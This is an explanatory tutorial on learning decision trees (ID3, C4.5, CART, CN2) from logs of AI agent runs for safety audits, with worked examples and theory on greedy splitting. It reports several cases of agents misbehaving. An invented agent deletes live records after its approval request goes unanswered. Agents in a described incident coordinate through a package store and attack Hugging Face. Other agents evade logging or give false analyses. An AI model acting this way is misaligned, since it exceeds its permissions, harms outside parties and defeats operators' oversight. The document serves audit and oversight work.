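# Learning decision trees from logs of AI behaviour for safety audits

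## What a behaviour log holds and what an auditor wants from it

Decision-tree learning turns a table of past cases into if-then rules. Each row describes one case, and one column gives the outcome to predict. The learning program picks a test on one of the other columns, splits the rows by the result, and repeats this within each group. The result looks like a flow chart, and each path from top to bottom is a rule. Banks and hospitals have applied the method to loan applicants and patients for decades. In a safety audit of an AI system, each case is a stretch of the system's activity, and the outcome is whether the system broke a rule set by its operators.

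Agents most need this kind of audit. They are language models with software that lets them run commands, open files, query databases and send messages. An agent works in a loop, which the software logs. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual log as a sequence of triples, each containing written reasoning, an action such as a shell command, and whatever the environment returned. Some logs hold more. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) built HarnessAudit, a framework for checking agents on 210 workplace and everyday tasks. They record every tool call, resource access, message between agents and change of state. They also write down in advance which agent may use which tool, so that the log can be checked against those permissions.

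In the invented excerpt below, an agent must repair a nightly sales report. It has read and write permission on the company's live database, and the company's safety rule forbids deleting live records without a human's approval.

| Step | Reasoning | Action and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out why the report failed | read file: nightly.log | error: duplicate order numbers |
| 2 | Count the duplicates | query live database: list duplicates | 212 rows |
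| 3 | Deletion needs approval | request approval: delete 212 rows | no reply after 10 minutes |
| 4 | (none recorded) | query live database: delete duplicates | 212 rows deleted |
| 5 | Rebuild the report | run script: rebuild.sh | finished without error |
| 6 | Tell the user | send message: the report works again | sent |

The agent's closing message is true, so an auditor who checked only that message would pass this run and miss the violation two steps earlier. Liu and colleagues designed their framework to address this problem. Across ten agent set-ups, they found that completing a task did not reliably indicate that the agent had completed it safely. They also found that violations accumulate as runs get longer, so run length is an obvious feature to include in the table.

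### From a run to a row

A tree learner cannot take the excerpt as it stands. It needs one row for each *run*, meaning one complete episode of the system's activity, however many events that episode contains. The columns are *features*, properties that a program or a reader computes from the log of the run. The last column is the *label*, the outcome that the tree is to predict, here "violation" or "safe". A *violation* is a run in which the system broke a stated safety rule. The invented run above might yield this row:

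| Write access | Approval request unanswered | Helper script run | Outside host contacted | Tool calls | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | none logged | 6 | violation |

There is no column for "deleted live records without approval" because it would restate the label, and the learner would return a rule the company already had. The useful features describe the circumstances in which the AI broke that rule.

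"None logged" is a more careful entry than "no", because the log may be missing events. At step 5 the agent ran a script, and the log has one line for it. As Bühler and colleagues point out, an agent's own log records the command that started a script but not the files the script read or the hosts it contacted. They propose monitoring the agent from outside, at the operating-system level, where every file access and network connection leaves a trace whether or not the agent reports it. They add that some model providers return the reasoning in encrypted form, so an auditor can see the agent's actions but can't read its reasoning.

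The row also omits the order of events. An approval that arrived after the deletion would produce much the same row as one that arrived before it, unless the auditor adds a feature to record the difference. Bühler and colleagues offer some evidence that a summary this crude can still retain useful information. For 77 tasks with three runs each, they reduced every run to the commands it executed, the files it touched and the hosts it contacted. Sets of runs of the same task were more alike than sets that included a run of another task in 92.2% of comparisons. However, telling one task from another is probably easier than telling a safe run from a run of the same task that contains a violation.

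Labelling a run requires a written rule to compare it against. In HarnessAudit, the permission list averages about 55 entries per task, of which about 28 name forbidden tools. A program can check a log against such a list mechanically, but only if the log has the right fields. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) allows three verdicts on a run: it complied, it violated the rule, or the record is insufficient to decide. The paper proves that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contain, the rule is undecidable for that log, however many events it holds. If the approval entries were removed from the invented excerpt, the log would still show the deletion at step 4 in full, but nobody could tell whether it broke the rule. The auditor would then have to leave the run out or guess, and guessing would put errors into the labels.

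The law partly determines which fields a log contains. *Article 12* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, requires that high-risk AI systems be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The events must be relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, and to monitoring the system after it reaches the market and while it is in operation. The article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification: the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. It leaves the fields open for every other high-risk system, so a log could plausibly satisfy the article and still lack a field that a given safety rule depends on. The requirement does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets its start at 2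 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, and at 2 August 2028 for AI in products that fall under the EU safety laws in Annex I.

### The size of a real record

One might ask why an auditor would bother with rows at all when the full log is there to read. An incident of July 2026 gives the answer. Agents that OpenAI was running through ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks, found a way to communicate through a shared store of software packages, and many of them went on to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the account of three outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI with the record. (METR is a research organisation that evaluates AI systems.)

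About 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. The investigators had to extract these from 1.2 million raw entries because the agents had split their files into hundreds or thousands of fragments each. The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts with written reasoning, one for each agent run. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Even a transcript of two million tokens would take one person about a hundred hours to read.

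The investigators had other AI agents do most of the reading, which cost roughly $400,000 in computing credits. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. METR reports that one agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a figure, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. Some of the tool calls logged in the transcripts were also false. The investigators thought that a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the agents' errors, but that nobody could have done the work by hand in the time available.

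A table with 1,300 rows, by contrast, fits in a spreadsheet, though a person or a program still has to read the transcripts to fill it in. Some cells are easy to fill in. OpenAI picked out 1,196 of the transcripts with a plain text search for the name of the message board, and anyone can repeat that search and get the same answer. Other cells, such as whether the reasoning mentions that an action is out of bounds, need a judgement from a person or a model. Each judgement answers a narrow question about one run, so an auditor can check a sample of them far more easily than a thousand pages of narrative.

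Numbers from the same incident illustrate the measures auditors use to judge a rule produced by a tree. Such a rule is a description of the form "if these conditions hold, expect a violation", whereas a safety rule is a norm that the operator sets. An example of such a description is "if the agent used the message board, it joined the attack on Hugging Face", where joining the attack counts as the violation.

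A rule's *precision* is the share of the runs it flags that are violations. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 of them joined the attack, so a rule that flags board use has a precision of about 58%.

*Recall* is the share of all violations that the rule flags. It is nearly 100% here, but this means very little because the investigators worked from transcripts of agents that had touched the board, and so would have missed any attacker that had not. A reliable estimate of recall requires a thorough search for violations among the runs that the rule did *not* flag.

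The *base rate* is the share of all runs that are violations. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks. If the total was 20,000, the base rate was 3.5%, and a larger total would make it lower. A precision of 58% looks impressive compared with that. If the auditor's table had contained only the 1,200 agents on the board, the base rate would also have been 58%, and the rule would have flagged every row and been useless to the auditor. Because the base rate in a table depends on which runs were included, an auditor who receives a table from a company should ask how the runs were chosen before looking at any rule.

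### Three questions, and two kinds of access

Auditors come to a table like this with different questions, and it is easy to answer one while believing that one has answered another.

An auditor may want to know *what the system does*. If an AI system approves or refuses refunds, for example, the label is the system's own decision, so the auditor doesn't need a safety rule to label the log. The tree is then a simplified copy of the system that people can read.

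Or the auditor may want to know *when the system breaks a rule*. The label is then "violation" or "safe", and the tree predicts violations by finding recorded conditions under which they are common. A monitor or human reviewer can use these conditions to choose which runs to check, and for that purpose it doesn't matter much why the conditions and the violations occur together.

Often, though, people want to know why the violations happen and what to change to stop them. They can't learn this from the message-board rule. METR found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat, and so came across the board, usually had a task that was impossible to solve as intended. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible in this way. Perhaps shutting the board would have prevented the attack. Or perhaps the impossible tasks were a confounder, driving both the use of the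 board and the willingness to attack, and the agents would have found another route. The columns "used the board" and "joined the attack" would look the same in either case.

An auditor can use a tree to learn, at best, what the AI did and when. To learn why, someone has to change a condition and see whether the behaviour changes, or add assumptions about causes that the table does not contain.

Changing a condition requires access to the system, which auditors often lack. The investigators at OpenAI could read the transcripts and ask for more data, but they could not query the model behind most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. That left a fixed log, which an auditor can sort and count in any way but cannot extend. If no agent in the log had both write access and a human supervisor on call,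 the log cannot show how an agent would behave with both.

An auditor who can still query the model is in a much better position, because they can construct the missing combination and run it, or repeat a run changing only the permission in question. For the refund system, the auditor can invent as many customers as the tree needs and collect a decision on each. Agents are harder to test this way because the same agent does not always act the same way on the same task, so a single new run settles little. Bühler and colleagues ran every task three times for this reason. Still, an auditor who can rerun an AI system can test many claims that they could only infer tentatively from a log.

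### Why a tree

A decision tree is useful to an auditor because its predictions can be traced to specific runs, though some other statistical methods would predict violations from such a table more accurately. Each end point of the tree, or *leaf*, holds the runs that passed the same tests. The path to a leaf can be read as a rule, such as "if the agent had write access and its request for approval went unanswered, expect a violation." Each leaf also shows how many runs it holds and how many of them were violations. If a leaf holds twelve runs, the auditor can read the relevant steps in those twelve transcripts in an afternoon, which would not be feasible for 1,300. The company under audit can do the same, and can dispute a particular table cell or label instead of the whole finding.

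Two people or language models may summarise the same log differently. An auditor can't check either summary by counting runs in the log, because neither includes a count to compare against.

An auditor can also use the count beside each rule to spot weak ones, since a rule based on three runs otherwise reads the same as one based on three hundred. The auditor can't tell from the count whether the learner missed a better rule, because that depends on how the learner chooses its tests. The classic methods choose, at each point, the test that most reduces uncertainty about the label.

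## How ID3 turns a log into rules

ID3, the best known of these methods, began with a chess problem. In *Induction of Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1986) recounts that Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, set the challenge of deciding, from patterns on the board alone, whether a player with a knight would lose to a player with a rook within a fixed number of moves. Nothing in Quinlan's program depends on chess, so it can also take a table of agent runs as input.

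This example uses an invented log of 16 runs, small enough to work through by hand. Six runs are violations and ten are safe. Each run has three yes-or-no features. W records whether the agent had write access beyond what its task needed, C whether it received conflicting instructions, and L whether the run took more than 50 steps.

| W: extra write access | C: conflicting instructions | L: more than 50 steps | Runs | Label |
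|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 2 | violation |
| yes | yes | no | 3 | violation |
| yes | no | yes | 1 | violation |
| yes | no | no | 3 | safe |
| no | yes in 3 runs, no in 4 | yes in 5 runs, no in 2 | 7 | safe |

With the rows sorted like this, a reader can find the pattern without a program, but a real log would list hundreds of runs by date, with dozens of other columns.

### Entropy and information gain

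An auditor who draws one of the 16 runs at random has a 6 in 16 chance of drawing a violation. Information theory measures how much the auditor then learns from seeing the label. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the less likely outcome carries more: 1.415 bits for a violation in this log, and 0.678 bits for a safe run. *Entropy* is the average of the two, weighted by how often each occurs. For a set of runs S in which a share p are violations, the formula is:

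H(S) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

For the whole log this gives 0.375 × 1.415 + 0.625 × 0.678 = 0.954 bits. Entropy is zero when every run in the set has the same label and reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the runs are violations.

A split on a feature divides the set into smaller sets, each with its own entropy. *Information gain* is the fall from the entropy before the split to the average entropy after it, where each smaller set counts in proportion to its size:

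Gain(S, F) = H(S) − Σ (|Sᵥ| / |S|) × H(Sᵥ)

The sum is over the values v of feature F. Sᵥ is the set of runs in S where F has the value v, and the vertical bars mean the number of runs in a set.

For example, six of the nine runs with write access are violations, which gives an entropy of 0.918 bits. The seven runs without it are all safe, so their entropy is zero. The weighted average entropy after the split is 9/16 of 0.918, or 0.517 bits. The table below gives the same calculation for all three features, with gains calculated from unrounded figures.

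| Feature | Runs with "yes" (violations) | Runs with "no" (violations) | Average entropy after the split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W: extra write access | 9 (6) | 7 (0) | 0.517 | 0.438 |
| C: conflicting instructions | 8 (5) | 8 (1) | 0.749 | 0.205 |
| L: more than 50 steps | 8 (3) | 8 (3) | 0.954 | 0 |

Length gains nothing because violations are exactly as common among long runs as among short ones.

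### The algorithm

ID3 starts with the full table and applies the following steps to it, and then to every smaller set that a split produces.

1. If all runs in the set have the same label, make a leaf with that label and stop.
2. If the set is empty, because no run in the table had this value of the feature, make a leaf and stop. The original ID3 leaves it without a label. Quinlan recommends giving it the most common label in the set one level up.
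3. If the runs have different labels but no remaining feature can tell them apart, make a leaf with the more common label and stop.
4. Otherwise, calculate the information gain of every feature not yet tested on the path to this set.
5. Split the set on the feature with the highest gain, with one branch for each of its values.
6. Return to step 1 for each of the new sets.

Step 3 comes up often in agent logs, since agents do not always repeat their behaviour. When a leaf contains runs with different labels, Quinlan considers either keeping the share of each label as a probability or taking a majority vote. He found that the vote produced fewer errors. An auditor should still keep the share, because a majority vote would label a leaf "safe" even if four in ten of its runs were violations.

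Quinlan also describes a statistical test for tables that contain errors. The test stops a branch from growing when the best remaining gain could easily be due to chance. It serves the same purpose as pruning.

The procedure is *greedy*, meaning that it takes the best single split at each node and never revises it. Quinlan's reason is to limit computation, since far too many trees fit the table to generate them all and keep the simplest. Hunt's earlier Concept Learning System, from the 1960s, searched a few levels ahead before committing to each test, which let it find subtle patterns but sometimes took a great deal of computation. ID3 does not look ahead, so its running time grows only in proportion to the number of runs, features and splits. Quinlan acknowledges that it may therefore overlook a better tree.

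ID3 also saves time by starting with a random sample of the table, which Quinlan calls the window. It builds a tree from the window and tests it on the other cases. If the tree gets any wrong, ID3 adds some of those cases to the window and builds a new tree. Quinlan reports that a few rounds were enough for tables of up to 30,000 cases and 50 features.

An audit log may grow every day, but ID3 cannot add a run to a finished tree. *Incremental Induction of Decision Trees* (Utgoff, 1989) presents a method that revises the existing tree as each case arrives and produces the same tree ID3 would have built from the full table.

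### Growing the tree

Write access has the highest gain on the full log, so ID3 splits on it first. The seven runs without extra write access are all safe and become a leaf. The nine runs with it have an entropy of 0.918 bits, and ID3 recalculates the gains of the other two attributes on these nine runs only.

Splitting on conflicting instructions now gains 0.558 bits, because all five runs that had them are violations and only one of the other four is. Splitting on length gains 0.252 bits, although it gained nothing on the full table. The three long runs with extra write access are all violations, as are three of the six short ones. A feature can therefore gain nothing at the top of the tree and still matter further down, which is one way greedy splitting misses conditions that act together.

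Counting errors would not have shown that length is useful here. If each set takes its majority label, the nine runs contain three errors both before and after a split on length. Entropy falls because the three long runs all have the same label. *The CN2 Induction Algorithm* (Clark and Niblett, 1989) gives a similar reason for scoring rules by entropy instead of accuracy.

ID3 splits the nine runs on conflicting instructions, since that gain is higher. The five violations become a leaf. Four runs remain, one of them a violation, and length separates it from the others perfectly. The finished tree has four leaves, which read as four rules:

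| Rule | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| If the agent had no extra write access, expect a safe run | 7 | 0 |
| If it had extra write access and conflicting instructions, expect a violation | 5 | 5 |
| If it had extra write access, no conflicting instructions and more than 50 steps, expect a violation | 1 | 1 |
| If it had extra write access, no conflicting instructions and at most 50 steps, expect a safe run | 3 | 0 |

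The final split, on length, has a gain of 0.811 bits, the highest in the tree, yet it isolates a single violating run. Gain is an average over the runs at a node, so it doesn't show how much evidence supports a split. Multiplying each gain by the number of runs at its node gives a fairer comparison. The total uncertainty in the 16 labels is about 15 bits, of which the split on write access removes about 7, conflicting instructions about 5, and length about 3. Pruning might well remove the one-run leaf, and an auditor should place little confidence in it until more similar runs appear.

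The four rules label all 16 runs correctly, but that is weak evidence for them. Quinlan explains that at least one tree, and usually many, will fit a table perfectly unless two cases have identical features but different labels. He judged ID3 on cases it had not seen. In one test, he built trees from random samples of a fifth of 715 distinct chess positions, and the trees classified over 84% of the rest correctly. In a simpler chess problem, the figure was 98%. These results show that the method can find real patterns, but agent logs are harder because, unlike the features in Quinlan's tables, an auditor's columns rarely determine the outcome fully.

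The rule with one run also shows how a rule can improve once it is taken out of the tree. In *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, Quinlan (1987) describes a method that treats each path as a separate rule and generalises it, using the original table to judge how reliable the result is. The rules he obtained were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases. In the 16-run log, the condition "no conflicting instructions" can be removed from the one-run rule without making the rule less accurate on these runs. The rule becomes "if the agent had extra write access and took more than 50 steps, expect a violation", and it covers three runs, all of them violations. The tree had divided those runs between two leaves because it had already split on conflicting instructions. Three runs are still very few, but an auditor who read only the tree would have thought that just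 one run supported the rule.

### Features with many values

Suppose the auditor leaves the run's ID number in the table. Each run has its own number, so a split on it produces 16 branches with one run each. Every branch has zero entropy, so the gain is the full 0.954 bits, more than twice that of write access. ID3 would split on the ID number and stop. The resulting 16 rules would take the form "if this is run 11, expect a violation", and none would apply to a new run.

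The ID number is an extreme case of a general bias towards features with many values. Quinlan notes that dividing one value of a feature into two never lowers the gain and nearly always raises it, even if the division is meaningless. A research group in Ljubljana found this problem in medical data, where the program chose the patient's age, in nine ranges, over features that specialists considered more relevant. In an agent log, the same bias would favour the task name, the user's name and the start time.

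Quinlan's remedy is the *gain ratio*. It divides the gain by the *split information*, which is the entropy of the feature's own values:

Split(S, F) = −Σ (|Sᵥ| / |S|) × log₂(|Sᵥ| / |S|)

The ID number has sixteen equally common values, so its split information is log₂ 16, or 4 bits, and its gain ratio is 0.954 / 4 = 0.239. Write access divides the runs nine to seven, which gives a split information of 0.989 bits and a gain ratio of 0.443, so write access now ranks first.

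The ratio can also mislead, because a very lopsided split has split information close to zero and can get a high ratio from a tiny gain. Quinlan therefore considers only features whose gain is at least the average across the candidates. On the 16-run log, this safeguard makes the tree split on the ID number after all, one level down. Among the nine runs with extra write access, the ID number gains 0.918 bits, conflicting instructions 0.558 and length 0.252. The average is 0.576, so conflicting instructions fall just short, although their ratio is nearly twice that of the ID number. Only the ID number qualifies, and splitting on it puts each of the nine runs in its own leaf.

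The Ljubljana group's solution was to allow only two branches per split and sort a feature's values into two groups. This can still favour features with many values, such as the ID number, although Quinlan writes that it cannot. If one group contains the ID numbers of the six violating runs and the other contains those of the ten safe ones, the gain is again the full 0.954 bits, and the gain ratio is 1, the maximum. Finding the best grouping also takes a lot of computation, because a feature with 20 values, such as the first tool that an agent called, can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways.

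The auditor has to judge which columns to keep, because no formula can settle it. Before running ID3, the auditor should remove columns that only identify a run. Features such as the task name are harder to decide on, because some tasks may really provoke more violations than others. It may be better to replace the name with a property that a new task could share, such as whether the task involves a live database.

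### What C4.5 and CART changed

Two later programs are more common in practice than ID3. C4.5 is Quinlan's own successor to it, published in 1993. CART, short for "classification and regression trees", comes from a 1984 book by four statisticians, Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone. Wu, Kumar and colleagues (2008), in *Top 10 algorithms in data mining*, describe both, with Quinlan among the authors. C4.5 uses the gain ratio by default and allows a split to have two or more branches. CART allows only two branches and measures uncertainty with the *Gini index*, which for two labels is:

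Gini(S) = 1 − p² − (1 − p)² = 2p(1 − p)

CART's measure is the probability that two runs drawn at random from the set, with replacement, have different labels. Like entropy, it is zero when all the labels agree and highest when they divide evenly. On the full log it is 0.469. A split on write access lowers it by 0.219, a split on conflicting instructions lowers it by 0.125, and a split on length leaves it unchanged. It ranks the features in the same order as entropy does, both here and at the next node, so it produces the same tree.

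#### Numeric thresholds

ID3 requires features with a fixed set of values, so in the 16-run log someone had to decide in advance that "long" means more than 50 steps. C4.5 can use the step count directly and find the cut-off. Quinlan's *Improved Use of Continuous Attributes in C4.5* explains that C4.5 sorts the cases by the feature's value, considers the midpoint between each pair of neighbouring values, and keeps the midpoint that scores best.

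Suppose that the four runs with extra write access and no conflicting instructions took 18, 27, 41 and 64 steps, and that only the longest was a violation. The possible thresholds are 22.5, 34 and 52.5, with gains of 0.123, 0.311 and 0.811 bits, so C4.5 would choose 52.5. The log has no runs between 41 and 64 steps, so any threshold in that gap would fit equally well, and the choice of 52.5 doesn't show that violations start after 52 steps.

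A numeric feature with many distinct values also has an unfair advantage, because each possible threshold is another chance to fit the labels by luck. Quinlan's paper corrects for this by subtracting log₂(N − 1) / |S| bits from the gain, where N is the number of distinct values in the set S. For the four runs above, the correction is log₂ 3 / 4, or 0.396 bits, nearly half of the gain. With 1,000 runs and 1,000 distinct values, it would be only 0.01 bits.

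To test the correction, Quinlan added 20 columns of random values, half of them numeric, to each of 20 standard datasets. The old version's error rate rose by an average of 12%. On the same enlarged datasets, the corrected version made 10% fewer errors than the old one, and its trees were about a third smaller. An auditor who adds every column the log can supply is doing much the same thing, but without knowing which columns are random.

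According to the scikit-learn guide *Decision Trees*, the popular Python library's trees do not currently support categorical variables, meaning features whose values are names. An auditor who uses it has to turn a feature such as the agent's role into numbers. A separate yes-or-no column for each role is safer than a code from 1 to 5, because a threshold on the code would group roles by their arbitrary numbering.

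#### Missing values

Agent logs often have gaps, such as the "none logged" entry for outside hosts in the sales-report run. Treating "unknown" as one more value of the feature is risky because it can make the feature look more informative than it is. In an example from Quinlan's 1986 paper, a feature that carried no information appeared to provide a gain of 0.16 bits when its value became unknown in one case. Guessing the missing value is not much better. On a chess task with 39 features, the best of three methods guessed wrong about one time in five.

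C4.5 instead divides a run with an unknown value among the branches, in proportion to the number of runs with known values that went down each. CART looks for a *surrogate*, another feature whose split most closely matches the split on the missing feature. According to Wu and colleagues, a surrogate must do better than sending every run to the larger branch.

C4.5 and CART can make different predictions when a value is missing. For example, a new run might have conflicting instructions and more than 50 steps, but no record of whether it had extra write access. C4.5 sends 9/16 of the run down the branch with extra write access, which leads to the violation leaf, and 7/16 down the other branch, which leads to the safe leaf. It predicts "violation" because the larger share reaches that leaf. CART chooses the branch by length, which is the best surrogate for write access on this log. Short runs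 mostly had extra write access and long runs mostly did not, so length gives the right branch for 11 of the 16 runs, compared with 9 for always choosing the larger branch. The new run is long, so CART sends it down the branch without extra write access and predicts "safe".

Neither prediction deserves much trust. The auditor should find out how many runs reached a leaf through a missing value, and why the value is missing. If agents that break rules also tend to evade logging, a missing value is itself evidence of rule-breaking, and a separate column for "write access not logged" would make it visible to the auditor.

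### Trees and rule lists

A program can also learn rules without building a tree. The usual method is *covering*, in which the program searches for one good rule, adds it to a list, removes the runs that the rule covers, and repeats the search on the remaining runs. Clark and Niblett's CN2 uses this method. It scores each candidate rule by the entropy of the runs it covers, and accepts the rule only if a significance test indicates that the pattern is unlikely to be due to chance. When no further rule passes, CN2 ends the list with a default rule that predicts the most common label.

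On the 16-run log, with the strictest threshold that Clark and Niblett used (99%), CN2 would return a very short list:

1. If the agent had extra write access and conflicting instructions, expect a violation (5 runs, all violations).
2. Otherwise, expect a safe run (11 runs, 1 violation).

The first rule scores 9.8 on the significance test, which requires 6.6. The rule "No extra write access, so safe" covers seven runs without an exception but scores 6.58, just below the threshold. The test is only approximate for counts this small. The one violation without conflicting instructions gets no rule of its own and falls under the default. That is reasonable if it was a labelling error, but an auditor who has to account for every violation would prefer the tree, which shows it.

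Clark and Niblett compared CN2 with ASSISTANT, a descendant of ID3, on three sets of medical records. On new patients, the strict version of CN2 was right in 82%, 71% and 36% of cases, and ASSISTANT with pruning in 78%, 68% and 42%. In the second set, on breast cancer recurrence, always predicting the more common outcome was right in 71% of cases, as often as CN2 and more often than ASSISTANT. An auditor therefore has little reason to prefer either CN2's rule lists or ASSISTANT's trees for their accuracy.

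The forms differ more in how people can read and quote them. A path through a tree states all of its conditions, so a rule taken from it is true of the log on its own. In a list, each rule applies only to runs that none of the earlier rules caught. The tree from the 16-run log can be rewritten as a list with just one condition per line:

1. If no extra write access, safe.
2. Otherwise, if conflicting instructions, violation.
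3. Otherwise, if more than 50 steps, violation.
4. Otherwise, safe.

This list is shorter than the four rules in the earlier table and makes the same predictions. But if someone copies its second line into a report as "conflicting instructions lead to violations", the claim is false for three of the eight runs with conflicting instructions. Clark and Niblett acknowledge that this dependence on order makes individual rules harder to understand. Anyone who quotes a rule from a list in an audit should include the conditions it inherits from the lines above.

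Every rule from a tree has to begin with the same feature, here write access, even if that feature doesn't matter for the rule, whereas a rule in a list can begin with any feature. CN2 also searches more widely for each rule, because it keeps a set of partly built candidates at every step, 15 in Clark and Niblett's tests, and extends all of them. If it kept only one, they note, it would grow a rule just as ID3 grows a single branch, and the search would always follow the condition that looked best on its own.

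## Why greedy splitting misses conditions that act together

A greedy learner scores each split on its own, so a feature that matters only in combination with another gets a score of zero. This weakness, usually called *myopia*, did no harm in the 16-run log because splitting on write access revealed the effect of run length. It causes problems when none of the relevant features has any gain on its own.

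### Two flags that each gain nothing

A second invented log holds 400 runs of an agent that looks after a customer database. Under the safety rule, the agent may delete records only if the user requests it and the operator's settings permit it. The agent breaks this rule in two ways. If a user requests a deletion that the settings forbid, it deletes the records anyway. If the settings permit deletion but nobody has requested one, it deletes old records to tidy up.

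| Deletion requested | Deletion permitted | Runs | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 100 | 0 |
| yes | no | 100 | 100 |
| no | yes | 100 | 100 |
| no | no | 100 | 0 |

A violation occurs when exactly one of the two flags, request and permission, holds. This pattern is called *exclusive or*, or XOR. Half of the runs are violations, so the entropy of the log is 1 bit. Violations make up 100 of the 200 runs with a request and 100 of the 200 runs without one. Splitting on the request therefore leaves each set with an entropy of 1 bit, so the gain is zero. The same is true of splitting on permission.

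Suppose the table also records whether the run started before noon, which has nothing to do with the violations. By chance, 55% of the morning runs and 45% of the afternoon runs are violations. That imbalance gives a gain of 0.007 bits, so ID3 splits on the start time.

| Feature | Runs with "yes" (violations) | Runs with "no" (violations) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion requested | 200 (100) | 200 (100) | 0 |
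| Deletion permitted | 200 (100) | 200 (100) | 0 |
| Started before noon | 200 (110) | 200 (90) | 0.007 |
| Request and permission disagree | 200 (200) | 200 (0) | 1 |

About 6% of irrelevant columns that divide the log in half would show an imbalance at least this large, so an auditor with 20 such columns has roughly a 70% chance of finding at least one that does. Even a column with 101 violations on one side and 99 on the other would rank above both flags.

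After the split on start time, if the two kinds of violation are equally common in the morning, splitting the morning runs on either flag still gains no information, so ID3 chooses another irrelevant column. With only these three columns, it would eventually have to use the flags, but the tree would have eight leaves when four are enough. With dozens of irrelevant columns, many branches would have no runs left before ID3 reached the flags. A strict version of Quinlan's stopping test, at the 99% level, would reject the split on start time because its gain could be due to chance. It would return a single leaf with 400 runs, half of them violations. The auditor might then conclude that the recorded features don't predict violations, although the two flags together predict every one.

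A simple fix is to add a derived feature, "request and permission disagree", which separates the runs perfectly in one split, as the last row of the table shows. But someone has to think of that feature or add a column for every possible pair. Twenty features make 190 pairs and 1,140 triples, and each new column raises the chance of an accidental match.

Most combinations of conditions don't need this treatment. Suppose the agent never deletes anything unasked, and so violates the rule only when a user requests a deletion *and* the settings forbid it. The log then has 100 violations and an entropy of 0.811 bits. All the violations are among the 200 runs with a request, so splitting on the request gains 0.311 bits, over 40 times the gain from splitting on start time. Splitting on permission gains the same amount as splitting on the request. ID3 picks one of the two, and the other then separates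 the remaining runs perfectly. A greedy learner can find both conditions this way because, with a plain AND, each raises the violation rate on its own.

### What the theory guarantees

Comparing whole trees and keeping the best would avoid the problem, but this is hard in general. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) credits Laurent Hyafil and Ronald Rivest with proving in 1976 that finding the best tree within a size limit is NP-hard. No known method solves every problem of this kind in time that grows only as a power of the problem's size, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. This result concerns the worst case, so the best tree for a particular log may still be easy to find. Greedy splitting can also do badly in the worst case, producing trees arbitrarily larger than the best one.

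Michael Kearns and Yishay Mansour studied when greedy growth is guaranteed to succeed. *Universal guarantees for decision tree induction via a higher-order splitting criterion* (2020) explains that they treated each split as a "weak hypothesis", a predictor that only has to be slightly better than guessing. If some feature meets that standard at every node that still has mixed labels, the tree's errors keep falling as it grows. In the 400-run log, neither flag meets it at the top of the tree. The start time appears to, but its advantage would vanish on new runs.

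Blanc, Lange and Tan (2019), in *Top-down induction of decision trees*, analysed scoring each feature by its *influence*, the probability that changing it alone, in a randomly chosen case, changes the label. Each flag in the 400-run log has an influence of 1, and the start time has an influence of 0, so a learner that split on influence would find the four-leaf tree immediately. Blanc and colleagues point out that when the label is the XOR of two features, a learner that splits on correlation with the label may build a tree exponentially large in the total number of features before it does better than guessing.

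An auditor can't measure a feature's influence from a fixed log, because that requires knowing what the agent would have done in the same run with one flag changed. An auditor who can rerun the agent can find this out, but one with only the log has to use gain instead.

Fortunately, gain works better for *monotone* patterns, in which switching a condition on can turn a safe run into a violation but never the reverse. The AND example is monotone if the second condition is recorded as "permission missing". For these patterns, influence and correlation rank the features identically when all combinations of features are equally common. *Provable guarantees for decision tree induction* (2020) gives a guarantee for ID3, C4.5 and CART on monotone patterns, provided that the features are statistically independent. If the best balanced tree has s leaves, a greedy tree can come within ε of its error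 rate with at most this many leaves:

s^Õ((log s) / ε²)

The symbol Õ hides constants and smaller factors. Even without them, a four-leaf tree and an ε of 10 percentage points give a limit of 4²⁰⁰ leaves, which is no practical assurance for a log of 400 runs. The theorem limits how quickly greedy trees can grow as the pattern becomes more complicated. No one can improve the limit to a fixed power of s, because Blanc and colleagues constructed monotone patterns for which ID3, C4.5 and CART all need more leaves than that. Their result disproved a conjecture from 2009.

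Greedy splitting is also less likely to miss an XOR when the flags are unevenly distributed. Suppose users request deletion in 30% of the 400 runs, the settings permit it in 20%, and the two are independent. The agent behaves as before. Then 80% of the runs with a request are violations, because permission is usually missing, compared with 20% of the runs without one. Splitting on the request gains 0.236 bits, and ID3 finds the whole pattern in two steps.

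Brutzkus and Daniely (2019) proved a general version of this in *ID3 Learns Juntas for Smoothed Product Distributions*. A *junta* is a label that depends on only a few of the recorded features. They showed that if the features are independent and the frequency of each is changed by a small random amount, ID3 learns juntas of about log n features out of n in a reasonable time. ID3 still fails on some distributions, including the balanced XOR log. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025) calls the corresponding hardness result "extremely brittle" and extends the positive result to features that depend on one another, but uses a different algorithm.

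A slight imbalance in the flags helps greedy splitting find them only if the log is large enough. If users requested deletion in 55% of runs and the settings permitted it in 55%, splitting on either flag would gain about 0.007 bits, no more than the start time gained by chance. In a log of 40,000 runs, either flag would still gain 0.007 bits, while an equally lucky split on an irrelevant column would gain about 0.00007.

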